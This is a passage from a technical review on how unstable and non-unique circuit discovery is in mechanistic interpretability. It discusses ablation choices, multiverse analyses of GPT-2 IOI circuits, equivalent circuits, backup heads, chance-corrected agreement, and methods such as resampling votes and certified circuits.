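The same choices that change these scores also affect which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers whose algorithms are known because a program called Tracr compiles them from written instructions. One model outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries no useful information except each token's position, which is the same for every input. Counterfactual ablation preserves this information and zero ablation destroys it, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation.

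Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the true circuit when they tested three discovery algorithms that use or approximate counterfactual ablation, and the algorithms appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to the one that counterfactual ablation requires and made all three algorithms operate on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

So some of the sensitivity is legitimate, because the tests measure different things. But that doesn't justify sensitivity to settings such as the number of prompts in an average, which no analyst changes in order to ask a new question about the model.

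### Attempts to fix the settings

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, responded by standardising the test. Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactuals. To keep the cutoff from deciding the comparison, they measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One of their two scores is

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

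where $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the edges. A perfect method scores 0.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with averages (lower is better). A version that scores whole components got 0.38, and random circuits got 0.75. Mueller and colleagues point out that the benchmark favours circuits found with counterfactual values, because the test also uses counterfactual values. They also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, so that EAP's results could be checked against the true edges. There, EAP did slightly better with averages (0.78, where 1 is perfect) than with counterfactual values (0.73). A standard test makes results comparable, but its rankings depend partly on how closely each method resembles the test.

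A circuit found under one convention can fail completely under another. *Circuit Condensation* uses counterfactual values throughout, and some of its circuits for completing Python documentation score 0.00 when tested with averages instead. A circuit for the same task in another model still scores 0.92 with averages.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) want to make the result less dependent on any one replacement value. They require the circuit's output to stay within a set distance of the full model's output for every value that the excluded parts can take over a continuous range of inputs. They use verification software to prove that it does. The analyst still has to choose the range and the distance, and the experiments cover only vision models.

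Some differences between analyses come from coding errors, so a published circuit can depend on a line of code that the methods section doesn't mention. Huang found existing code that was supposed to switch off one attention head but instead zeroed part of the layer's output after the model had mixed all the heads together. On the copying task, the faulty and corrected versions shared none of their five most important heads, and their scores were almost uncorrelated (0.057). With the corrected code, the ranking of the heads hardly differed between two halves of the prompts (a rank correlation of 0.974).

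### Running every defensible combination

Changing one setting at a time doesn't measure how much two reasonable analysts would disagree overall. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, used a method from psychology called multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible combination of choices and reports the whole range of results. Mahale applied it to GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using the library that Miller and colleagues had released. Mahale preregistered the study, publicly fixing the analysis and thresholds before the main run.

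The plan varied seven settings: seven discovery objectives, seven forms of ablation, four kinds of counterfactual, four output metrics, three cutoffs, two prompt variants and five seeds that determine the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Some forms of ablation don't use a counterfactual, which reduced the plan to 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One discovery objective crashed every time, which left 15,840.

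Only 7,561 of these specifications produced a circuit. For the other 52.3%, no circuit met the cutoff. This happened in 0.3% of the specifications that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance drops when the circuit is removed, and in 78% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the results below instead of the planned 25%. These results also leave out disagreement about whether there is a circuit to report, since about half of the analysts would have had none.

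### From a circuit to a statement

Two circuits can differ in many edges and still support the same description. Mahale therefore wrote a fixed rule, in code, that turns each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The main version of the rule has two parts:

1. Find which band of layers (early, middle or late) dominates the circuit.
2. Classify the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed according to how many components it touches.

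This gives nine possible statements, such as "late layers, sparse". A coarser version gives only the layer band, and a finer one adds the parts of the input that matter most. Another set, meant for people affected by a decision, starts with the input.

The flip rate is the chance that two different specifications, picked at random, give statements that don't match:

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1}.$$

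$N$ is the number of specifications and $n_c$ is the number that lead to statement $c$, so each term of the sum is the chance that both specifications lead to that statement. If six of ten specifications lead to one statement, three to another and one to a third, the sum is $\frac{6}{10} \cdot \frac{5}{9} + \frac{3}{10} \cdot \frac{2}{9} + 0 = 0.4$, and the flip rate is 0.6.

For the nine statements, the flip rate was 73.2%, against a preregistered threshold of 20%. The highest possible value with nine equally common statements is about 89%. The statements were distributed as follows:

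| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

Of the two most common statements, one places the behaviour in early layers and the other places it in late layers. Mahale considers them contradictory. But in the table, the layer band varies with the size of the circuit. About 74% of the sparse circuits are in late layers, and 84% of the distributed ones are in early layers. Both statements could be true of one network if its few strongest edges are near the output and a larger circuit adds many weaker edges near the input. Even then, a regulator who received only one of the statements would be misled.

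### How circuit size affects the headline

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and this affects nearly every overall figure in the study. The median Jaccard index across pairs of circuits was only 0.04, but this is a poor guide to how much two circuits of similar size overlap. A circuit of 10 edges can't have an index above 0.001 with a circuit of 10,000, even if the larger one contains it completely. In about 47% of pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other, which by itself limits the index to at most 0.04.

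The flip rate has a similar problem because the statement includes a size class. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 27.5%. Also removing the size class from the statement lowered it to 27.1% (95% interval 25.5% to 28.6%). This is still above the 20% threshold, but fixing the size reduced the flip rate more than fixing any of the seven choices did.

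The correction also reverses the comparison between discovered and random circuits. Mahale drew random circuits of the same sizes as the discovered ones and assigned them statements by the same rule. Across all sizes, the random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7%, so they seemed more stable than the discovered ones. Within the same size, their flip rate was 42.3%, against 27.5% for the discovered circuits, so discovery does find something about the network.

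Even the corrected figure needs care, as the results for each size show:

| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

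At 5,000 and 10,000 edges, all circuits of a given size lead to the same statement, so the flip rate is zero. Random circuits already do this at 1,000 edges, because that many random edges touch all 156 components. These zeros occur because the rule produces the same statement for different large circuits, and they pull the average down. Without the two largest sizes, the average flip rate is about 45% for the discovered circuits and 70% for the random ones. So for circuits small enough to count as explanations, two analysts who agree on the size would still disagree on the statement almost half the time.

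Mahale found that the circuits barely agree beyond chance on which prompts they get right, so their disagreement isn't only a matter of wording.

### Which choice matters most?

Mahale also calculated the flip rate among specifications that share one setting but may differ in all the others. This is what would remain if a standard fixed that setting for everyone:

| Setting fixed | Remaining flip rate | Reduction, in percentage points |
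|---|---|---|
| Output metric | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| Form of ablation | 70.1% | 3.0 |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% | 3.0 |
| Cutoff | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Counterfactual | 70.9% | 2.2 |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Prompt-sampling seed | 73.1% | 0.1 |

The output metric affects the statements more than any other setting, but fixing it leaves most of the disagreement in place. Its effect is easy to miss when looking at circuit size, because the metric explains only 0.7% of the variation in the logarithm of circuit size, while the combination of ablation and counterfactual explains 78.8%. A standards body that looked only at circuit size would regulate the ablation, which has little effect on the statements.

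The last row shows that giving all analysts the same prompts won't make them agree, but it doesn't prove that the sample of prompts is harmless. If a new sample changed the statement at random under every combination of settings, two analysts with the same seed and different settings would disagree as often as before, so fixing the seed would remove none of the disagreement. Measuring the sample's effect requires comparing specifications that differ only in the seed. The result is also compatible with the low overlaps that Méloux and colleagues found when they resampled prompts, because a statement can stay the same while many edges change.

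A standard could fix the metric, the ablation and the circuit size together, but the table can't show how much disagreement would then remain. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it as of August 2026.

### A criterion for filing circuits with a regulator

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, this documentation includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of measures that help users interpret the outputs. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

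Mahale proposes a test for any provider that wants to use a circuit as evidence. The provider first lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the rule that turns circuits into statements. It then runs the combinations and calculates $\pi^*$, the share that leads to the commonest statement. The evidence is fit to file at tolerance $\alpha$ if

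$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With a tolerance of 20%, four out of five specifications have to agree. In the IOI study, 41.1% agreed. Even the coarsest statement for affected people, which had only two versions, reached 72.9% agreement. The provider also has to report the flip rate, the discarded specifications and the results within groups such as circuit size.

This test is attractive because the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right. But the provider decides which settings count as defensible and how vague the statement may be, and a statement vague enough to fit every circuit would always pass. The test is also more lenient than it sounds, because if exactly 80% of specifications agree, the flip rate can still be between 32% and 36%, well above the 20% that Mahale preregistered as the threshold for instability.

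Regulators may also never need the test. Annex IV requires the "general logic" as part of the design specifications, alongside the main design choices and what the system optimises for. It doesn't mention circuits, and a provider might satisfy it without mechanistic interpretability.

### The call for auditing guidelines

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field needs shared rules for checking its claims. Their main example is two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in networks that had learned group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2025 a third paper found that both accounts were partly correct, but that they were impossible to compare because their experimental methods differed.

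Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms that don't fit into a paper. Researchers would develop guidelines from these discussions and could revise them later. Early examples of these guidelines include repeating activation patching with several prompt distributions, running the method on a null baseline such as a random model, and reporting negative cases. Lan and colleagues also want software that links each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on and warns readers when one of these fails. They cite precedents such as MIAME, which specifies what biologists have to report about a microarray experiment.

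Fixed standards could discourage new methods, an objection Lan and colleagues answer by saying that the guidelines should be minimal and that passing a checklist shouldn't count as proof of quality. A harder problem is that the platform needs many active users and doesn't have them yet. Guidelines also have limits. In Lan and colleagues' own example, researchers could have seen sooner that the two papers weren't comparable if there had been a rule about reporting methods, but they still needed new research to work out what the networks were doing.

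## When two circuits look different, do they compute something different?

Two analysts can find circuits for the same behaviour that share hardly any edges. The disagreement is serious if the circuits describe different computations, but fairly harmless if they are different routes through the same one. The Jaccard index can't distinguish these cases because it only measures edge overlap.

### Six correct circuits in one tiny network

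Non-identifiability, the problem of several equally good explanations, is easiest to understand in a network small enough to check by hand. Suppose a network has to answer "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is 1. It has four hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1),$$

$$h_3 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_4 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The network outputs "yes" if $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$ is greater than 0.5. This sum is 2 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

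A circuit here is any set of units left after the others are set to zero. There are 15 circuits, including the whole network, and six of them answer every input correctly. Two of the six need all their units. One consists of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which detect when one input is on and the other is off. The other consists of $h_3$ and $h_4$, which count the inputs that are on and cancel the count if it reaches two. These two circuits share no units and suggest different algorithms, but checking their answers can't show which explanation is right.

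A stricter test that requires a circuit to reproduce the sum as well as the answer would rule both of them out. Each gives a sum of 1 where the full network gives 2, so only the full network passes. The number of acceptable explanations therefore depends on the test, and Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

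Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues as the most systematic demonstration of the problem. Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean functions (logical rules like the one above) and checked every candidate explanation. They used both of the usual strategies, finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Several circuits had zero error, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

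A workshop paper, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, examines when this happens, again in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Networks with wider hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness, which is discouraging if we hope sparser models will have a single explanation. Networks trained on simpler tasks had one causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits, probably because a simple task needs few units and a network of a given size has more left over.

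### Backup heads and counterweights

Language models are redundant too, as the backup heads for IOI in GPT-2 small showed. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another layer's effect increased. This surprised them because layers are never knocked out in normal use. The compensation also makes it unclear whether to attribute the answer to the layer that normally contributes to it or to the parts that compensate when that layer is removed.

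Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for individual attention heads, using a million tokens of ordinary text for Pythia-1B. If a head adds 1.0 to the logit of the right token, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.6, later components have made up for the other 0.4. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair for many heads in later layers, though it was imperfect.

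Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "backup" parts are already active in the intact model, rather than waiting until something breaks. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds. The intact model gets 5 − 2 = 3. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The later neuron appears to have offset 2 points of the loss, although it is still following the same rule.

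To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues changed a signal gradually instead of deleting it. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two core neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect. The researchers set these neurons to a dose $\lambda$. A dose of 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite version of the statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the answer, and fitted the line

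$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

If a component switches on only after a failure, its response would stay flat and then jump. If it always responds to the core, its response follows a straight line, with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ if it works against the core. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach showed the same linear response, and all seven opposed the signal. For the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues tested only components that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportions may differ for other components.

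Whichever account is right, removing one component at a time underestimates its importance. Redundancy also means that a procedure such as ACDC may keep only one of several equivalent edges, and which one it keeps can depend on the order of testing. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, showed this by shuffling the order in which ACDC tests the attention heads within each layer while keeping the threshold the same. The resulting IOI circuits had 353 edges on average. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

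### Nearly separate circuits for the same task

Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits that differ as much as possible. Their method learns which edges to keep and adds a penalty for reusing edges from circuits it has already found. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that share only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test sentence. They found similar pairs for the other tasks they tried, with indices between 0.05 and 0.11.

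When Chen and colleagues removed either IOI circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%. This leaves room for doubt about their conclusion that the model contains several distinct mechanisms that are all active during normal operation. Removing one circuit left the other intact except for the 96 edges they share, so the other should have kept working if it were independent. Either the shared edges are essential or the rest of the network interferes with what remains.

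The first possibility fits another of their results. Across 20 runs with the penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Those 11 edges alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time, and a circuit of three edges reached 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%. As Chen and colleagues say, no single edge is indispensable, but the circuits do seem to share an important part.

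The three-edge circuit also shows that a circuit can pass the accuracy test while leaving out most of what the full model does. It runs from the input through the first MLP block to head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. The circuit carries no information about where the head should attend, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head probably lowers John's score more, which would be enough for the circuit to score "Mary" higher.

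Stricter tests make the circuits more alike, as in the tiny network. Chen and colleagues used another discovery method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. The lowest index between any two IOI circuits was 0.06 when the circuits only had to favour the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every word.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, many faithful circuits with low overlap must exist. If every edge adds a small amount to the result, a huge number of sets of edges will have nearly the same total. These differences don't change the answer as long as the right name scores clearly higher than the others. The proof assumes that the contributions add up roughly linearly near the model's normal state, which is harder to justify when the test sets about 96% of the edges to zero.

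### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a more controlled test, keeping the task the same and changing only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, and the bands range from rare to common in the models' training data. A fifth condition mixes the bands in their natural proportions. They used only lowercase words and gave each band the same mix of word lengths.

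They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew three new sets of prompts for each model and each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. The counterfactual prompt replaced the repeated words with other words from the same band, which left no pattern to copy. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own condition. Removing a circuit from any of the five models left almost no correct answers.

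This table gives the average overlap between circuits and their average accuracy on the condition used to find them and on the others:

| Model | Jaccard index, same condition | Jaccard index, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
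| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Overlap generally falls as the models grow, even when only the sample of prompts changes. Switching to a different condition lowers the index by only a further 0.013 to 0.032. These gaps are statistically reliable, so the words do influence which edges ACDC selects. But the circuits work almost as well on the other conditions as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation, meaning that the circuits look specialised for rare or common words but don't behave that way.

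In the largest model, circuits transferred better from rare words to common words than the reverse, which the averages don't show. Circuits from the two rarer bands were right 92.1% of the time on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were right only 71.7% of the time on rare words. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 80% and 86% on their own words, so circuits from common words lack something that rare words need. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits have about 2,500 edges and the others about 2,100. This is consistent with all the words using a single mechanism, with rare words needing more of it, but the circuits still aren't fully interchangeable.

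### The edges that most circuits share

To find out what the circuits have in common, Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions they appeared in. The edges found in all five, the strict core, recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. In the models above 70M, adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in accuracy between the strict core and the full circuit.

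Requiring an edge to appear every time excludes many edges that ACDC usually finds. If ACDC has an independent 80% chance of selecting an edge in each of five conditions, the edge appears in all five only 33% of the time, but in at least three 94% of the time. The small intersection that Chen and colleagues found across 20 runs has the same problem. An edge with a 90% chance of selection in each run would appear in all 20 only 12% of the time.

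Even the strict core contains the heads whose role in copying is best understood. Previous-token heads mark each word with the word before it. Induction heads use these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head belong to the strict core. By contrast, only 1–2% of the edges specific to one condition appeared in all three of that condition's circuits. Most of these edges also ranked too low by EAP-IG score to enter a circuit of the same size, so they are borderline edges that a small change in the prompts can add or remove.

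In another test, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges labeled as specific to one condition to the strict core, then measured how much accuracy rose on each condition. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose by 0.756 on the condition the edges came from and by 0.733 on the others. These similar gains are weaker evidence that the edges are generic than they appear, because the added edges seem to have included every edge in that condition's circuit outside the strict core. Some of those edges are shared by up to four conditions, so they would help the other conditions too. Two results point to this: the 0.756 gain equals the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit, and edges found in only one condition reportedly contribute almost nothing. The accuracies in the table don't have this problem, because they come from running whole circuits on other prompts.

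Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the models' internal states between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. However, the swaps worked best late in the network, in the last layer for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. By then the state probably contains the answer, so a successful swap gives little evidence about how the model worked it out.

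### Testing a circuit by its edges or by its components

These results depend on how strictly the researcher tests a circuit. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B but none of A's other edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps only that edge and replaces the rest with counterfactual values. Source-level evaluation keeps everything A sends to later components, because A is the source of at least one selected edge.

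Source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core was right about 12% of the time at the edge level and about 97% at the source level. A researcher who used only source-level evaluation would conclude that the strict core was sufficient, even though most of its accuracy at that level came from edges that ACDC hadn't selected for it.

### Would the method notice a real difference?

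Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists unless the method can detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task where a cue at the start of the prompt indicated which of two rules to use. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word after it. The other was to ignore the earlier words and answer from a table memorised in training.

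Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads in the upper three layers damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLP blocks there did the reverse. In these six models, the circuits that ACDC found for the same rule had an average index of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and their accuracy on the other rule was 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

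So the procedure can detect a difference as clear as that between attention heads and MLP blocks. Two mechanisms that use mostly the same heads in different ways would be harder to tell apart. ACDC also makes one decision per edge for the whole prompt, so it wouldn't reveal whether rare and common words used the same edge at different positions.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, using another 75 circuits. These circuits also transferred well, and the edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did better by a statistically reliable margin on the words used to find them, and the difference was 1.9 percentage points. The circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, so that pattern may be specific to the copying task. All the main results come from one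 family of models, and the copying study could easily miss advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues give three possible reasons why circuits vary: ACDC may be unstable, several small circuits may be equally valid, or the model may contain several independent pathways. They consider the first two well supported and the third unproven. Testing the third would require disabling several of the circuits, separately and together, to see whether each can do the task without the others. Chen and colleagues measured 46% accuracy after removing one circuit, which shows why it isn't enough for each circuit to work when tested alone.

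### Do the circuits make the same mistakes?

Two circuits can be equally accurate but fail on different sentences. Mahale checked for this in the IOI study, which varied the analyst's settings and found that the resulting statements often conflicted. On average, two circuits were either both right or both wrong on 60% of examples.

Some of this agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

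$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' mistakes were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If two circuits are each right 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An observed agreement of 82% then gives a kappa of 0, and 91% gives 0.5.

In Mahale's study, kappa was 0.015, so almost all the agreement was expected by chance. Mahale presents this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues, arguing that if the circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, they should tend to succeed and fail on the same examples.

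The Pythia study's results look much more like the other study's after correcting for chance agreement. Its circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the four larger models, but they were also more accurate, and with the average accuracies in the table above, chance alone would produce agreement of about 79–92%. In an appendix, Bayat Makou and colleagues report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It is near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands.

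Circuits from the same band agree less than circuits from different bands, which is odd. The way the researchers paired the examples may explain this. Two circuits from the same band always come from different draws, and each draw has its own test prompts. If the researchers tested each circuit on the prompts from its own draw, they were comparing results on unrelated examples, and kappa would be near zero even for identical circuits.

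Mahale's result may have the same problem. The study used five prompt-sampling seeds and two prompt variants, and Mahale describes the seed as a source of variation in the evaluation set. About 80% of circuit pairs differ in their seed, so if each circuit was tested on the set from its own seed, those pairs were compared on different prompts. Only about a tenth of pairs share both the seed and the prompt variant. Calculating kappa for those pairs alone would show whether the circuits really make unrelated mistakes.

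The two studies also compare different kinds of circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and studied circuits that do the task well, except in the smallest model. Mahale varied the scoring method, the ablation, the metric and the size. At one end of the size range, accuracy averaged 51%, which is no better than guessing between two names, so these circuits can't be alternative versions of a working mechanism. But circuits that fail the task don't explain the whole result, because kappa was between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size, even where average accuracy reached 95%.

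A low kappa would not prove that two circuits use different mechanisms, either. They could share the same main path but leave out different minor edges. When the model only slightly prefers the right name, leaving out a minor edge can change the answer, and different omissions may change it on different sentences. The circuits would then make unrelated errors despite having the same basic mechanism. Kappa is also undefined when both circuits are always right, so we can't use it to compare the two perfect IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found.

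Bayat Makou and colleagues show that different edges are not enough evidence of different computations, at least when only the frequency of the words changes. Mahale shows that circuits found with different settings may fail on different inputs, so the same can't be assumed for them. An analyst with two dissimilar circuits should run both on the same new prompts at the edge level and compare each one's answers with the full model's. If only one circuit's answer differs from the model's on some prompt, the two can't both be complete explanations of the model's behaviour, even if their average accuracy is identical.

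## How can circuit discovery be made more stable?

When different samples of prompts produce different circuits, an analyst can repeat the discovery on many samples and combine the results. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely using bootstrap resampling and reporting a measure of how much the circuits vary. This measures the instability. To reduce it, the analyst also needs a rule for choosing which edges to keep.

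### Counting votes from five runs

Suppose a signal travels along edge 1 and then reaches the output through either edge 2 or edge 3, each of which is enough on its own. Five discovery runs on different samples of prompts select these edges:

| Edge | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared first step | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |
| 2. Route to the output | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 3 |
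| 3. Alternative route | | | | ✓ | ✓ | 2 |
| 4. Minor contribution | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 |
| 5. Irrelevant, high score by chance | | ✓ | | | | 1 |
| 6. Irrelevant, always overrated | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |

Each run returns a circuit that works. Strict intersection keeps only edges 1 and 6, which don't reach the output, so the combined circuit fails. A majority vote keeps edges 1, 2, 4 and 6, and this circuit works. Both rules remove edge 5 but keep edge 6, which every run includes by mistake.

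A majority vote can also lose the route. If five votes split 2–2–1 among three interchangeable routes, none has a majority. But a majority vote tolerates ordinary sampling noise much better than a unanimous one, which helps explain why Bayat Makou and colleagues recovered far more accuracy with edges found in most conditions than with edges found in all of them.

More runs can't settle a choice between interchangeable routes. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in another paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). Two nodes, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with A alone, B alone or both reproduces every output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two single-node circuits are the same size. Researchers can rule out both by intervening on the nodes. If they force A to 1 while the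 input is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit that contains only B still predicts 0. Doing the same to B rules out the circuit that contains only A. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions will distinguish the routes.

### Filtering edges by the sign of their scores

An edge's score can be positive in one sample, meaning that the edge helps the behaviour, and negative in another. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small changed sign at least once across ten samples of IOI prompts. They propose removing such edges before building the circuit. Their filter draws ten bootstrap resamples, runs EAP-IG on each, and computes a confidence interval for each edge,

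$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}},$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's ten scores. The edge stays if the whole interval lies on one side of a fixed threshold.

This interval is too narrow for judging stability. The standard deviation across bootstrap resamples estimates how much a score would vary with new prompts. Dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ instead measures how precisely ten resamples determine their average. If an edge has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the filter's interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16, so the edge passes a threshold of zero. Without the division, the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.30 and the edge fails. Adding resamples also makes the filter more lenient, because the interval shrinks even though the prompts stay the same.

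The filter's effect on faithfulness depends on the score used. In the MIB benchmark, CMD measures how far circuits are from matching the full model, while CPR rewards circuits for performing the task as well as possible. On the validation data, the filter improved CPR in all six combinations of model and task, but worsened CMD in four. For IOI in the model Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285 (lower is better). One possible reason is that CMD includes very large circuits, which can't approach the full model if the filter has permanently removed many of its edges. Nikankin and colleagues did not measure whether the filtered circuits overlap more from one sample to the next.

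### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use a much stricter vote and prove a guarantee about its result. Their procedure works with any discovery method that decides whether each component or edge is in the circuit:

1. Make a random subset of the data by deleting each example with probability $p_{del}$.
2. Run discovery on the subset and record which components it selects.
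3. Repeat this for a first batch of subsets, and use the votes to guess whether each component belongs in or out.
4. Draw 1,000 new subsets and test each guess. Certify a component as in if the evidence shows that discovery would select it in more than a share $\tau$ of all possible subsets, and as out if discovery would reject it that often.
5. Abstain on every other component, and build the circuit from the components certified as in.

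The test corrects for the number of components, so the chance of even one wrong certificate is at most 0.1%. With $\tau = 0.95$ and the 3,840 components of the main image network, a component needs about 98% of the votes to be certified.

The guarantee covers any combination of up to $r$ additions, removals and substitutions of examples, even if an adversary chooses them. The radius is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{del}} \right\rfloor.$$

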